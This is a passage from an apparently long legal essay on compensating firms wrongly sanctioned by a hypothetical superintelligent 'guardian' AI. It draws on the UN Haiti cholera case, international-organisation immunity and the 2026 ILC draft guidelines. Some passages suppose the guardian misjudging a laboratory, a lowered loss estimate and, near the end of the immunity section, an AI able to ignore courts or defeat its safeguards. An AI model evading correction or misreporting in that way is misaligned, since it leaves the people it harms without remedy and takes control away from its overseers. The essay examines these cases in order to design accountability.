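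The damage to the director's reputation adds to the loss. The Iranian awards suggest around €50,000 for this, as does a more recent case about an EU press release. The EU's anti-fraud office had published findings about a research project with enough detail to identify a Greek scientist, and the media reported the story. The General Court ordered the European Commission to pay her €50,000, according to JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*. The director has the kind of evidence that Jannatian lacked, because a bank closed his account and a university withdrew its invitation. A similar award would bring the total to €1.85 million, though €50,000 seems low for someone a superintelligence has publicly suspected of making a weapon.

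### Whether the guardian's own records could prove the loss

A guardian could supply much of the evidence that Safa Nicu lacked. It probably monitored the laboratory's deliveries, payments and messages before it acted, so it may have evidence of which orders fell through and why. That evidence might even include the email in which the customer explained why it chose a rival.

The laboratory would have good reasons, though, to distrust the guardian's estimate of its chance of winning the contract. The estimate would come from the system that had just mistaken a vaccine for a weapon. That mistake could also have lowered the estimate, because a guardian that took the laboratory for a front would have doubted that it could win honest business. The operator would also have a financial motive to lower the estimate, since cutting it from 60% to 45% would save the operator €300,000. The laboratory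 could hardly tell whether such a revision was honest, particularly if the operator refused to reveal the data behind it for fear of helping real plotters.

People can test business forecasts, unlike predictions about plotters. The guardian could forecast the results of thousands of tenders involving laboratories it had never stopped. An outside auditor could then check whether the firms it gave a 60% chance won about 60% of the time. This would expose a general bias, such as underrating small firms, but it would not catch an operator that had altered a single figure.

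Whenever the guardian froze a firm's accounts, it could estimate what the freeze would cost the firm if it turned out to be innocent, and file the estimate with a court immediately. Filing early would help because nobody would yet know whether the operator would have to pay. Assuming innocence would keep the guardian's suspicions from affecting the figure. The estimate would also be useful before the freeze. If the guardian expected a freeze to cost an innocent laboratory €1.8 million, it would have a reason to consider sealing one room instead.

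A court could then hold the operator to the guardian's estimate of the loss while leaving the laboratory free to prove a larger one. Claimants would accept estimates that were too high and challenge those that were too low, so the operator would pay slightly too much on average. That seems fair when the operator holds nearly all the evidence. If the operator lost or withheld the records, the court could assume they would have supported the laboratory. EU judges have faced a similar imbalance in claims against the border agency Frontex. In *Alaa Hamoudi v European Border and Coast Guard Agency* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a claimant can establish through prima facie evidence and when a court must investigate for itself.

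The records could weaken the laboratory's claim by showing that the customer had preferred a rival for months and that its real chance of getting the contract was nearer 20%. That would cut the contract claim from €1.2 million to €400,000. The records would also contain private messages between people who never agreed to have them used as evidence, so a court would have to limit what each side could see.

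The same records could help people who do not know they have a claim. The UN and the EU wait for someone to complain, but a supplier may never learn that it lost an order because another firm's assets were frozen. A guardian could trace the order, work out the lost profit and give the operator the supplier's name. The operator could then offer the supplier compensation, and the supplier would not have to prove anything unless it thought the offer was too low.

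## Immunity from suit and the UN's refusal to pay for cholera in Haiti

If the guardian's operator has immunity from suit, even a laboratory with a perfect record of its losses will need somewhere other than a court to present its claim.

Immunity differs from other reasons for not paying because it prevents a judge from examining the claim. The operator might tell the vaccine laboratory that it did nothing wrong, that it made a mistake but no law makes it pay, or that it owes the money but has none. The laboratory can challenge any of these answers in court, where a judge will look at the evidence, the law or the accounts. An operator with immunity may still owe the money, just as a diplomat who wrecks a neighbour's fence may owe for the repairs even though the neighbour cannot sue.

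Over six years, the United Nations gave people in Haiti who had caught cholera something close to all four answers. Their case shows what can happen when a protector harms people by mistake and no court will hear their claims.

### The 1946 Convention

The UN's immunity comes from a treaty, the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946). Section 2 protects the organisation and its property from "every form of legal process" unless the UN has expressly waived its immunity in a particular case. Even then, a court cannot seize UN property to enforce a judgment, so a claimant who won would still depend on the UN's willingness to pay.

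The UN has immunity mainly because it works in countries whose governments and judges may be hostile to it. The United Nations (2014) has called immunity vital to the existence of any international organisation, and argued that without it such organisations would hesitate to open offices or run projects abroad. A guardian's operator could make a stronger version of this argument, because if any judge in any country could order it to lift a freeze, a real plotter would only need to find one sympathetic judge.

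But that argument mostly justifies shielding the guardian's decisions from courts. An order to pay the laboratory €1.8 million after the freeze has ended does not release a plotter or reopen a weapons workshop. Hostile courts could still pressure an operator with enormous awards, which is a weaker reason to keep money claims out of national courts too. It does not justify denying those claims a hearing everywhere.

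Section 29 of the Convention requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for disputes over contracts and other disputes "of a private law character". Private law covers disputes between ordinary people or firms, such as a landlord and a tenant, or a driver and the pedestrian he hits. The section names no court or tribunal and sets no deadline, a gap that the International Law Commission took up in draft guidelines in 2026. If a member state and the UN disagree about what the Convention means, the ICJ gives an opinion that both must accept, but a person with a claim cannot start that procedure.

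The UN accepts that it can owe money to people its peacekeepers harm. *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2016) describes the rules the General Assembly adopted for such claims in 1998. They allow up to $50,000 for an injury, illness or death, in line with local standards, and nothing for non-economic loss. Peacekeeping missions usually handle these claims through internal boards, and someone run over by a UN truck may well get paid.

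### How cholera reached Haiti

An earthquake in January 2010 killed about 220,000 people in Haiti and wrecked much of its already poor water and sanitation system. UN peacekeepers had been in the country since 2004, and a new contingent began arriving from Nepal on 8 October 2010. Its soldiers had finished their training in Kathmandu during a cholera outbreak, and Haiti had no recorded history of the disease. They moved into a camp near the town of Mirebalais, beside a stream that flows into the Artibonite, a river that tens of thousands of Haitians relied on for water.

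Alston, then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, described what investigators had pieced together. On 16 or 17 October a contractor came to empty the camp's waste tanks. The disposal pit was full, so the driver dumped his load, and a large amount entered the stream. By the next morning many people downstream were infected.

Cholera can kill an adult in less than 12 hours. It reached all ten of Haiti's administrative departments within a month. The United Nations' *A new approach to cholera in Haiti* (2016) cites health ministry figures of 794,630 suspected cases and 9,307 deaths up to 18 October 2016. Surveys by Médecins Sans Frontières suggest that the official count for the first six months may have missed two of every three deaths.

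In January 2011 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, appointed four experts to find the source of the outbreak. They reported in May that human activity had contaminated the stream with a South Asian strain of the bacterium, and they rejected the theory that the bacterium was already living in Haitian waters. They also said that cholera could not have spread as it did without bad water, poor sanitation and weak hospitals. They attributed the outbreak to a "confluence of circumstances" and concluded that it was nobody's fault. In 2013 the same four experts wrote in a scientific journal that people associated with the camp were the most likely source.

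UN officials quoted the no-fault finding for years. Alston pointed out that the experts seem to have meant only that nobody had spread cholera on purpose. They had not asked whether anyone had been negligent, the question that decides most injury claims. He also objected that they had conflated how the bacterium got into Haiti with why the country was so vulnerable to it.

A guardian's operator might similarly argue that a 90-day freeze ruined the laboratory only because it had no savings. English and American courts generally reject this kind of defence. For example, a careless driver has to pay for the whole injury even if the pedestrian had an unusually thin skull.

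### The petition and the reply

On 3 November 2011, lawyers filed a petition with the UN for about 5,000 cholera victims. They sought at least $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each person who fell ill and survived. They also asked for a national programme of clean water, sanitation and medical treatment, and for a public apology that accepted responsibility. *In Haiti, Cholera Victims Demand Payment From UN* (Mungcal, 2011) put the total at $250 million or more. In the terms of state responsibility, the victims sought compensation, satisfaction and an end to a continuing harm.

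The claimants asked for a commission to hear their claims because the UN had promised one in its agreement with Haiti about the peacekeeping mission. This standing commission was to settle private law claims that Haitian courts could not hear. The UN had made similar promises to other countries but, by its own account in 2014, had never set up such a commission.

The UN took more than 15 months to reply. On 21 February 2013 it told the lawyers that the claims were "not receivable" under Section 29, because considering them "would necessarily include a review of political and policy matters". The Institute for Justice & Democracy in Haiti, which represented the victims, complained that the UN had addressed the claims in two sentences and had not explained what the political matters were (IJDH, 2013). It asked for a mediator, a commission or at least a meeting. In July the United Nations (2013)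 refused all three. It said there was no basis for a mediator or a commission when claims were not receivable, and no need for a meeting. Most of the four-page letter was about the UN's work against cholera, on which it had spent more than $140 million.

Those letters relied on the scope of the UN's duty to provide a settlement procedure, rather than on immunity. The UN's lawyers had decided that this duty did not cover the claims. So the defendant's own legal office decided that there would be no hearing, and it did not publish the legal opinion behind that decision.

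The UN gave its fullest reasons in a November 2014 letter to four human rights experts. It said that Section 29 covers disputes like those between two private parties, and that it had mostly applied the section to contracts, the use of property and vehicle accidents. It considered claims that it had failed to adopt or carry out a policy to be matters of public law, between an individual and an authority, even if they called the failure negligence. The UN had refused other claims for similar reasons. In 1996 it turned down a request on behalf of 14 Rwandans who argued that peacekeepers had failed to protect people during the genocide. It also refused claims from relatives of people killed after the fall of Srebrenica in Bosnia, and from families in Kosovo who had suffered lead poisoning in camps the UN had set up.

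The distinction makes some sense. To decide the Rwandan claims, a tribunal would have had to judge how many soldiers the mission needed and what risks they should have taken, and national courts are often wary of such questions too. In the Haitian case, it would have had to judge how a camp disposed of its sewage, a duty Alston compared with those of any company or landowner.

He also warned that if a look at internal policies is enough to rule out a claim, nobody could ever claim damages from the UN. A former official who had dealt with such claims for ten years could name only one other refusal on these grounds, in Kosovo.

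The same distinction would hurt a guardian's victims even more. Private firms run sewage systems and drive trucks, but they don't freeze strangers' accounts to prevent a plague. Every block or sanction a guardian imposes is an exercise of public authority under some policy about risk. If a treaty for a guardian copied Section 29 word for word, the operator would have to offer a settlement to a cyclist hit by its van, but could refuse to hear the vaccine laboratory's claim.

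### Why the American courts dismissed the case

The victims sued in a federal court in New York in October 2013. The UN never appeared, but the US government argued on its behalf. A judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal on 18 August 2016 in *Georges v. United Nations*.

The victims' main argument was that Sections 2 and 29 form a bargain, under which the UN is immune from suit only if it gives people another way to settle their claims. Lawyers call such a requirement a condition precedent.

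The judges rejected the argument because of the treaty's wording. Section 2 contains one exception to immunity, an express waiver, and under an ordinary rule of interpretation, naming one exception excludes others. Drafters also usually make one promise depend on another with words such as "if" or "provided that", and no such words connect the two sections. The judges also gave weight to the US government's reading, which matched their own.

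The victims' case had support from the UN itself, which told the ICJ in 1998 that its immunity "does not leave a plaintiff without remedy", because Section 29 provides one. The judges thought this showed, at most, that the UN regarded Section 29 as a real obligation. On their reading, the UN could fail to meet that obligation and still keep its immunity.

The victims also argued that the UN had breached the Convention so seriously that it could no longer claim its benefits. The court did not decide whether the UN had done so, because individuals generally cannot raise a breach of a treaty in an American court unless a state objects to it, and no state had objected.

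That left the matter to Haiti, which could have protested or tried to take its disagreement to the ICJ, a route the UN's 2014 letter had noted was open to states. Alston urged the Haitian authorities to overcome their reluctance to press the case, but a poor country that relies on the UN for security and aid has obvious reasons to stay quiet. A government that relied on a guardian to stop engineered plagues might be just as reluctant to challenge its operator over one laboratory.

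The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without trying the facts, so it did not decide whether the UN had been negligent or owed anything. Other plaintiffs lost a second lawsuit, *LaVenture et al. v. United Nations*, in which they argued that the UN had waived its immunity by repeatedly promising to accept liability for damage caused by peacekeepers.

The *Georges* decision is hard to fault as a reading of the text, but a new treaty could easily be worded to avoid the same result. It could give a guardian's operator immunity "provided that" the operator offered an independent hearing. The treaty in the Haitian victims' case lacked that wording, which would have supported their argument.

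### From legal liability to moral responsibility

On 19 August 2016, the day after the ruling, Ban announced a new approach. A draft of Alston's report had recently leaked to the *New York Times*. The UN accepted a "moral responsibility" to the victims and promised them material help, but still denied legal responsibility. The UN had just won in court, so the ruling did not force this change. The win may have made the change easier, because some officials had held that nothing could happen while the lawsuit was pending.

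When an organisation is legally liable, the victim can insist on payment, and the loss determines the amount. An organisation that accepts only a moral responsibility can choose whom to help, how much to give and when to stop. Any payment it makes is ex gratia, meaning that it admits no legal duty to pay.

Ex gratia payments can arrive quickly, without years of argument about fault, and a payer who isn't worried about setting a precedent may be more generous. Alston noted that UN bodies have urged states to compensate the families of people killed in armed conflicts, ex gratia or otherwise, even where the legal duty is in dispute. If the operator sent the laboratory €1.8 million within a week, the laboratory would probably not mind that the payment was called a gift.

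Ban apologised on 1 December 2016, speaking in Creole, French and English. In his *Remarks to the General Assembly on a New Approach to Address Cholera* (2016), he told Haitians that the UN "simply did not do enough" about the outbreak and its spread, and that it was "profoundly sorry for our role". He did not describe that role or say plainly that peacekeepers had brought cholera into the country, so someone who knew nothing about the camp could take the speech as an apology for a slow response to a natural disaster. The apology still had some value as satisfaction, and the UN later reported that it had created considerable goodwill in Haiti.

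Money was one reason for stopping short of legal liability. If all the recorded victims had received what the petition asked for, the bill would have been:

9,145 deaths × $100,000 + 779,212 illnesses × $50,000 ≈ $39.9 billion

That was almost five times the UN's yearly peacekeeping budget. Officials and diplomats also feared that paying would attract more lawsuits, set a bad precedent and discourage countries from sending troops.

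Alston answered that the $40 billion was only what the claimants had asked for. At the General Assembly's ceiling of $50,000 per person, compensation for all the recorded deaths would have come to about $457 million, and probably less under local standards. He suggested that programmes for whole communities might suit the far larger number of people who had been ill. The UN's fear still had some basis, because the ceiling does not apply to gross negligence and the victims had accused the UN of knowingly ignoring the risk.

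A body that is immune from suit can admit that it owes money without letting a court judge it. In 1965 the UN agreed to pay Belgium a lump sum for damage done by UN peacekeepers. It accepted financial liability for their unlawful acts while stating that its privileges and immunities were unaffected. It later made similar agreements with Luxembourg and Italy.

### Payments to families or projects for communities

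The new plan called for about $400 million over two years. According to CGLJ's *UN Pledges Assistance to Haiti Cholera Victims, Avoids Legal Responsibility* (2016), $200 million was for treating cholera and improving water and sanitation. The other $200 million, which the UN called Track 2, was for the people the disease had hit hardest.

The UN considered spending the Track 2 money either on a fixed payment to each family that had lost someone or on projects that communities chose, such as water points, scholarships, small loans or a memorial. Ban proposed the community projects and left individual payments for further study.

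The case against individual payments was mostly practical. Many people had died at home in the first months without being recorded. Some patients had given hospitals false names because of the stigma. The civil register was incomplete, and some deaths in the cholera statistics may have had other causes. The United Nations thought officials might have to go from community to community to find out who had died. It also wanted to be sure it had enough money for a meaningful payment before raising anyone's hopes.

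These were real difficulties, although the UN had made them worse by refusing for years to look at individual claims. The lawyers had gathered 5,000 claimants by 2011, when memories were fresher and records more recent. A guardian's operator would have much less excuse, since the guardian would have a record of exactly whom it had blocked and for how long.

A community project also addresses a different loss from the one the victims suffered. A widow in a village with a new water point gains no more from it than a neighbour who lost nobody. She may be glad of the water, but she already had a claim to it as a citizen of a country that needed it. In the laboratory's case, the equivalent would be for the operator to keep the firm's €1.8 million and fund a science park in the same town.

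### What the fund received

The UN set up a trust fund for voluntary gifts. By the end of 2025 it had received $21,888,100.53, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds*. It received no gifts that year, and its balance after the last transfers was 56 cents.

The US aid agency, USAID, had given $10 million, nearly half of the total. South Korea and Japan gave about $2 million each, and Nepal gave $5,237. Most of the UN's 193 member states are not on the list. Donors also paid for medical work and water systems through other channels, so the fund's accounts understate what they spent on fighting cholera. The accounts are more useful for judging how far the promise to the victims was kept.

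The two UN agencies that ran the community projects received about $12.3 million from the fund. The table shows how much each family would have received for each death if the UN had divided different sums equally among the 9,307 deaths on record in October 2016.

| Sum | Total | Per death |
|---|---|---|
| The petition's minimum for a death | $931 million | $100,000 |
| Track 2 as planned | $200 million | $21,500 |
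| Everything the fund received | $21.9 million | $2,350 |
| Transfers to the agencies running community projects | $12.3 million | $1,320 |

At Haiti's national poverty line of $2.42 a day, $21,500 would have supported one person for about 24 years, and $1,320 for a year and a half. The families did not receive even the smaller sum, because the money went to projects.

Some of those projects helped people. The fund's *UN Haiti Cholera Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund 2024 Annual Report* counts 43 communities that had benefited. In the town of Saint-Marc an abandoned youth centre reopened, and another community got a solar-powered mill for its grain. One woman told the UN that it was the first time anyone had asked people there what they needed and then acted on it.

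But cholera had come back in October 2022, after more than three years without a confirmed case, and killed another 1,351 people by the end of 2024. The report warned that only $1.36 million remained and appealed for new contributions, but received none in 2025.

### A promise that depends on gifts

Alston had expected this. Before the fund had received any money, he pointed out that member states had covered only 18 per cent of the $2.2 billion that Haiti's national plan against cholera required. He asked why they would suddenly become more generous when the UN had neither apologised nor accepted legal responsibility. Ban did apologise a few months later, and the General Assembly recognised the UN's moral responsibility the same month, but this recognition did not oblige the states that voted for it to contribute to the fund.

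The plan was also circular. The UN did not want to consult victims about the package until it had the money, because it would have been wrong to raise their hopes and then disappoint them. So it had to ask donors to pay for a package that did not yet exist. Ban acknowledged in his speech that the donations might not arrive, and said that "other innovative, multi-funded solutions" might then be necessary.

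The victims' lawyers did not accept that the UN had merely failed to raise the money. About three years after the launch, they helped bring a complaint to UN human rights experts. The complaint, the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Violations of the Right to Effective Remedy*, called the new approach "fundamentally inadequate". The experts largely agreed. The clinic's *Clinic Complaint Prompts UN Experts to Urge Justice for Haiti Cholera Epidemic* reports that they traced many of the shortcomings to the UN's decision to accept moral rather than legal responsibility, and said that asking states for charity is "entirely different from payments linked to a legal obligation".

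The agencies running the community projects received about 6 per cent of the $200 million planned for Track 2. If an operator promised the laboratory €1.8 million and raised the same share from donors, the laboratory would get about €110,000, enough to cover its running costs for 17 days. A laboratory that the guardian froze after donors had lost interest would get nothing, even if its claim was stronger.

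Voluntary funding also unfairly favours victims whose cases get publicity. Donors give most readily while a disaster is in the news, so a televised mistake that hurt thousands of people might attract plenty of money, while a single laboratory misjudged by the guardian would attract none. The laboratory's director would also have to hope for sympathy from a public that had just heard the guardian call him a suspect.

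If the UN had been legally liable in Haiti, compensation would have become an expense of the organisation, which the UN Charter requires members to share. Payment would still not have been guaranteed, because nobody can seize the UN's property. A guardian's operator could give its victims the same protection and keep its immunity from national courts by accepting in advance that compensation is a debt and putting it in the ordinary budget.

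## What an immune body should offer in place of the courts

Treating compensation as a debt helps the vaccine laboratory only if someone other than the operator can decide that the debt exists, which is normally a court's job. Strangers harmed by an organisation they cannot take to court have often had nowhere else to go, although defenders of immunity say that such people do.

### The argument for immunity

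The argument for immunity has three premises: an international organisation has to act independently of any one country, national courts would threaten that independence, and people with claims against the organisation have other remedies. If all three are true, national courts can refuse to hear the claims without doing anyone an injustice.

The need for independence is the easiest part to accept. Reinisch (2025), the special rapporteur for the International Law Commission's project on disputes involving international organisations, gives two policy reasons for immunity in *Third report on the settlement of disputes*. Immunity lets an organisation function independently, and it prevents individual states from gaining undue influence through their courts. A guardian would need independence more than most bodies do, because it could not stop a government's weapons programme if that government's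 judges could order it to stand down.

The danger that national courts pose to an international body is easy to exaggerate. The treaties that set up development banks generally let people sue the banks in specified national courts, partly because investors are wary of lending to a borrower they cannot sue. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian farmers and fishermen sued the corporation, part of the World Bank Group, over a power plant it had financed, which they blamed for damaging their livelihoods. The corporation warned that a ruling against it would bring a flood of foreign lawsuits. The US Supreme Court still held that American law gave it no more immunity than a foreign government has, and that immunity generally does not cover commercial activity. The corporation has continued to lend since the ruling, though the villagers later lost because lower courts found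 that their case was really about conduct in India.

This evidence suggests that an international body can survive claims for money. But a development bank does not have to stop a plague within the hour, as a guardian might, so the evidence doesn't show that judges should be able to lift a guardian's freeze.

The last premise, that other remedies exist, matters most to the victim. *International Organisations Immunity from jurisdiction (2002)* accepts that even absolute immunity would be unobjectionable on access-to-justice grounds if the rules provided a fair way to resolve disputes outside national courts. Without one, a claimant has no remedy, however good the reasons for independence.

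### Reasonable alternative means

The leading case is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two British computer programmers worked for years at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt, although outside firms formally employed them. When the arrangement ended, they argued that German labour law had made them the agency's employees. The German courts refused to hear the claim because the agency was immune.

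The European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether this denied the two men their right to a court. It held that an important factor was whether they had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The agency had an appeals board for staff disputes, which its rules described as independent, and the men had not used it. They objected that they were not officially staff. The judges replied that the board could have decided that question, and that the men might also have claimed damages from the firms that had hired them out. The court unanimously ruled against them, accepting the board as a substitute without knowing whether the board would have heard their case.

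Some national judges have applied the test more strictly. In a dispute between the Western European Union, a defunct defence organisation, and a former employee named Siedler, the Belgian courts refused to recognise the organisation's immunity because they did not consider its internal appeals commission independent enough, partly because the member governments appointed the commissioners for short terms. This gives an organisation a practical reason to set up a decent tribunal, since with a poor one it may have to defend itself in a national court.

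The Srebrenica case showed the limit of this protection. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured an area that Dutch UN peacekeepers were supposed to protect, and killed about 8,000 men and boys. An association of relatives and ten individuals sued the UN and the Dutch state in the Netherlands, and the Dutch courts held that the UN was immune. In *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica v. the Netherlands* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the relatives' complaint. The UN had given them no other way to bring their claim, but the court held that the lack of an alternative does not automatically make immunity a breach of the right to a court.

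The judges also gave weight to the UN mission's purpose. The Security Council had authorised it to protect international peace and security, and the judges thought civil claims over such operations would let individual states interfere through their courts. They did not accept that an allegation as serious as failing to prevent genocide removed the immunity.

The legal position of a guardian's victims would probably be closer to that of the Srebrenica relatives than to that of the programmers. Freezing a suspected weapons laboratory is a security operation, and the guardian's operator would say that nothing matters more to international peace. So the laboratory might lose its case in Strasbourg even if the operator had offered it no remedy at all.

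### What the UN has offered instead

The UN provides independent judges for its own staff. It set up an administrative tribunal in 1949, and a few years later the tribunal awarded compensation to American employees whom the Secretary-General had dismissed. The United States argued that the General Assembly could refuse to pay. The International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that it could not, because the tribunal's judgments were binding. The UN has continued to operate for the seventy years since, with judges who can order it to pay.

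Companies that sell to the UN can usually go to arbitration, in which private judges chosen for the case make a binding decision. Strangers injured by peacekeepers mostly have to go to a local claims review board made up of UN officials. One likely reason is that employees and suppliers can refuse to deal with an organisation that offers them no remedy, while a pedestrian hit by a UN truck has no chance to bargain beforehand. The vaccine laboratory would be in the same position as the pedestrian.

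A claims board can settle small claims, such as one for a dented car, quickly and cheaply. But a 1997 report by the UN Secretary-General acknowledged that people might see the organisation as a judge in its own case. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal on the Third Report*, similarly objected that the organisation sets up such boards and in some cases appoints their members, and that mediation often takes place inside institutions it also created. He added that an organisation can still sue in the national courts that cannot hear claims against it. In the same way, a guardian's operator could sue the laboratory over an unpaid invoice, but the laboratory could not sue over the freeze.

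Arbitration is more independent, but it is expensive. Oyarzábal cites Austria's view that the cost is why private parties hardly ever go to arbitration with international organisations. The laboratory might risk the fees to recover €1.8 million, but a supplier would be foolish to risk them over a lost €10,000 order.

The UN's standard agreement with countries that host peacekeepers promises something better, the standing claims commission that the Haitian victims asked for. The UN and the host government would each appoint one member and choose the chair together. If they couldn't agree on a chair, either could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to choose. The 1997 report suggested that no commission had ever been set up because host governments lacked interest or claimants were satisfied with the local boards, but satisfaction can't explain the UN's refusal in Haiti.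 The agreement's weakness is that the UN and the host government must set up the commission together, and victims can't do it themselves.

The General Assembly's 1998 rules also limit what a board can pay, to $50,000 for an injury or death. Claimants generally have six months to file a claim, counted from the damage or from when they discovered it. The rules on property deal with repairs, replacement and the use of premises, so they do not clearly cover a lost contract.

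The same rules excuse the UN from paying for property damage caused by "operational necessity". Under a 1996 report by the Secretary-General, the commander must believe in good faith that the action is necessary, and the action must follow an operational plan. The need must be more than convenience and leave little or no time for a less destructive option, and the damage must be proportionate. A guardian would meet most of these conditions whenever it froze an innocent firm's accounts on strong evidence. The laboratory's best answer would be that the guardian had time to find a less destructive option. A human commander under fire may have seconds to choose, but a superintelligence could compare hundreds of milder measures in those seconds, including sealing one room.

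### Lead poisoning in Kosovo

In Kosovo the UN was the government, and it eventually let an outside panel examine its conduct. After the 1999 war, a mob burned down the Roma quarter of Mitrovica. About 600 displaced Roma, Ashkali and Egyptians ended up in camps in the north, and several of the camps were close to a lead smelter and its waste heaps. The UN mission knew about lead pollution in the area by 2000, when it closed the smelter. Families stayed in contaminated camps for more than ten years, and doctors found dangerous amounts of lead in the children's blood.

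The families filed claims with the UN in 2006. The UN rejected them five years later, saying they were not private law claims. The families also complained to the Human Rights Advisory Panel, which the UN mission had set up in 2006 to hear complaints against itself. The panel's members came from outside the UN, but it could only issue opinions and recommendations.

The panel agreed to hear most of the case in 2009. The mission then changed the rules to exclude complaints that the UN's own claims process might resolve, so the panel had to drop the case in 2010. It reopened the case after the UN rejected the claims. In February 2016 it found that the mission had violated the families' rights, including their right to health, and recommended a public apology and adequate compensation.

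The UN did not pay them. In May 2017 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, expressed profound regret and announced a voluntary trust fund for community projects, the same arrangement that was failing in Haiti. In the early 2020s, when some of the children who had grown up in the camps were already adults, Human Rights Watch reported that only one state had contributed and that the victims had received no individual compensation.

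The panel did give the families an independent account of what happened, which has some value as satisfaction. The people of Haiti never got such an account from a comparable body. But an operator could set up an excellent panel of this kind for the laboratory and lose every case before it without paying any compensation.

### The 2026 draft guidelines

On 29 May 2026 the International Law Commission adopted 12 draft guidelines on disputes involving international organisations. The commission approved the official commentaries on 23 July (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). Guidelines 8 to 12 deal with claims by private parties, and the commission's members argued at length over which verbs to use in them. Fife (2026) explained the choice of verbs on behalf of the drafting committee in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*.

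Guidelines are recommendations, so none of these words creates a duty by itself. "Should" marks advice. "Shall" usually marks a duty that the drafters took from existing law, which an organisation has to follow if a treaty or other rule already binds it.

Guideline 8 uses "should" to recommend settling disputes in good faith and by suitable means, with regard to any "disparity" between the parties. The reference to disparity, which was new this year, matters here because few disparities could be greater than the one between a laboratory and a superintelligence.

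Under Guideline 9, states are told that immunity "is to be respected". Several committee members wanted "shall", because many treaties already make respecting immunity a legal obligation, while others thought that guidelines should use only "should". The compromise is meant to be stronger than "should". The committee also removed the word "jurisdictional", so that the guideline covers immunity from the enforcement of judgments as well as from lawsuits.

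Under Guideline 10, organisations are to "endeavour" to settle disputes with private parties when immunity keeps those disputes out of court, which means they have to try. The committee rejected "shall settle" because it did not want to promise a result. The next sentence is firmer, with organisations required to "make provision for appropriate modes" of settlement, but Fife described this too as an obligation of conduct. So an operator that set up a serious claims procedure would comply even if the laboratory's case never reached a conclusion.

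Guideline 10 improves on Section 29 of the UN's 1946 Convention in one important respect, because it is not limited to disputes of a private law character. The UN relied on that limit to reject the victims' claims in Haiti and Kosovo. An operator that accepted the guideline could not dismiss the laboratory's claim merely because a freeze is an exercise of public authority.

Guideline 11, on access to justice, calls for courts, or "reasonable alternative means" such as arbitration and administrative tribunals, to be more widely accessible. Whichever is used "shall be effective" and must not amount to arbitrariness or a denial of justice. According to Fife, the wording is broad enough to include an ombudsperson. This breadth could be a weakness, since the Ombudsperson for the UN's al-Qaida list can get a person's name removed but cannot award money. The laboratory would have to argue that a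 remedy without compensation is not effective once the freeze has ended.

Guideline 12 applies the requirements of the rule of law and human rights to bodies that decide cases, including the independence of their decision-makers. Oyarzábal had asked the Commission to add accessibility to these requirements, because language, distance and poverty can keep people from a tribunal that is formally open to them. The committee did not add it. He had more success with his request for an express statement on access to justice. Guideline 10 ends with a sentence on the subject that uses "shall".

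The guidelines are not final, and governments and organisations have until 1 December 2027 to comment on them, according to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026). The guidelines cover only international organisations, so they would not apply to a company or a single state running a guardian.

### When nobody can compel the guardian

Immunity is meant to protect organisations from governments stronger than they are, but a guardian might be stronger than the governments. If it controlled the world's payment systems well enough to freeze any account, a court that ruled against it might have no way to make it pay. The Belgian courts put pressure on the Western European Union by denying it immunity, but the same pressure would not work on a guardian that could ignore the judgment.

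The safeguards therefore have to be in place before anyone switches the guardian on, while its operator still needs other people's permission. The best precedent comes from two governments that did not trust each other. In January 1981, Iran and the United States ended the Tehran hostage crisis with an agreement that set up a claims tribunal in The Hague. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine members, and the remaining three came from other countries. Iran also agreed that $1 billion of its frozen assets would go into an account at a Dutch bank. American claimants who won were paid from that account without needing Iran's approval.

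The tribunal has awarded American claimants more than $2 billion. Iran had promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but it stopped in the 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that it had broken this promise. By then most private claimants had their money. Iran made the original deposit to get the rest of its assets back, and once it had them it had less reason to keep paying.

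The treaty or law that authorises a guardian should include consent to a tribunal. The consent should cover every block and sanction, so that nobody can argue about what counts as private law. It should also prevent the operator from changing the rules for cases that have already begun, as happened in Kosovo. Consent alone would have given the laboratory a judgment but no money, which is roughly what the Roma families got.

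A deposit fixes that. If the operator expected to wrong 100 firms a year as badly as the laboratory, with losses of €1.85 million each, five years of claims would come to €925 million. It should pay in the whole sum at the start because, judging by the Iranian account, the first deposit is more reliable than the promise to refill it. But a guardian able to freeze the laboratory's account could also freeze this one, perhaps by mistake after misjudging a claimant. Spreading the money among banks in several countries would not help much against a superintelligence. It would be safer for the participating states to promise to pay the tribunal's awards from their own treasuries and recover the money from the operator afterwards.

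Payment can also fail for lack of evidence, because the operator has a reason to withhold the guardian's records if the remedy depends on them. The laboratory's bank can confirm the dates of the freeze, and the laboratory's accounts show what it normally spends. A tribunal could use that evidence alone to order an early payment of about €600,000 for running costs, and leave the contract and the director's reputation for a full hearing.

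The tribunal would still need to know whether the freeze was a mistake. It could give the operator 60 days to produce its evidence, in a closed hearing if publication would help real plotters, and rule for the laboratory if the operator produced none. This carries some risk of paying a plotter whom the operator could not expose without revealing how the guardian had caught him. The tribunal could reduce that risk by delaying payment in such cases. The ruling would not require the guardian to release anything dangerous.

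A guardian determined to defeat these arrangements could probably do it. One that stayed within its limited authority would have no reason to try.

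## Which of several bodies is responsible

Before a tribunal can order the operator to pay, it must find that the mistake was the operator's, and the operator may have good reason to blame somebody else. Suppose a foreign health ministry wrongly told the guardian that the vaccine laboratory had bought a dangerous virus. The company that developed the guardian had trained it to trust health ministries. The operator could have checked the report but left the freeze in place, and thirty states had signed the treaty that gave the guardian its powers. The laboratory could sue all of them and lose every case, because each defendant can point to something another did.

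### Whose act it was

Organisations act only through people and machines, so a court uses rules of attribution to decide which harmful acts legally count as the organisation's own. If the operator is an international organisation, the court would probably start with the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on such bodies. The UN General Assembly took note of them that December, according to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*, and the Commission admitted that several of them rest on limited practice.

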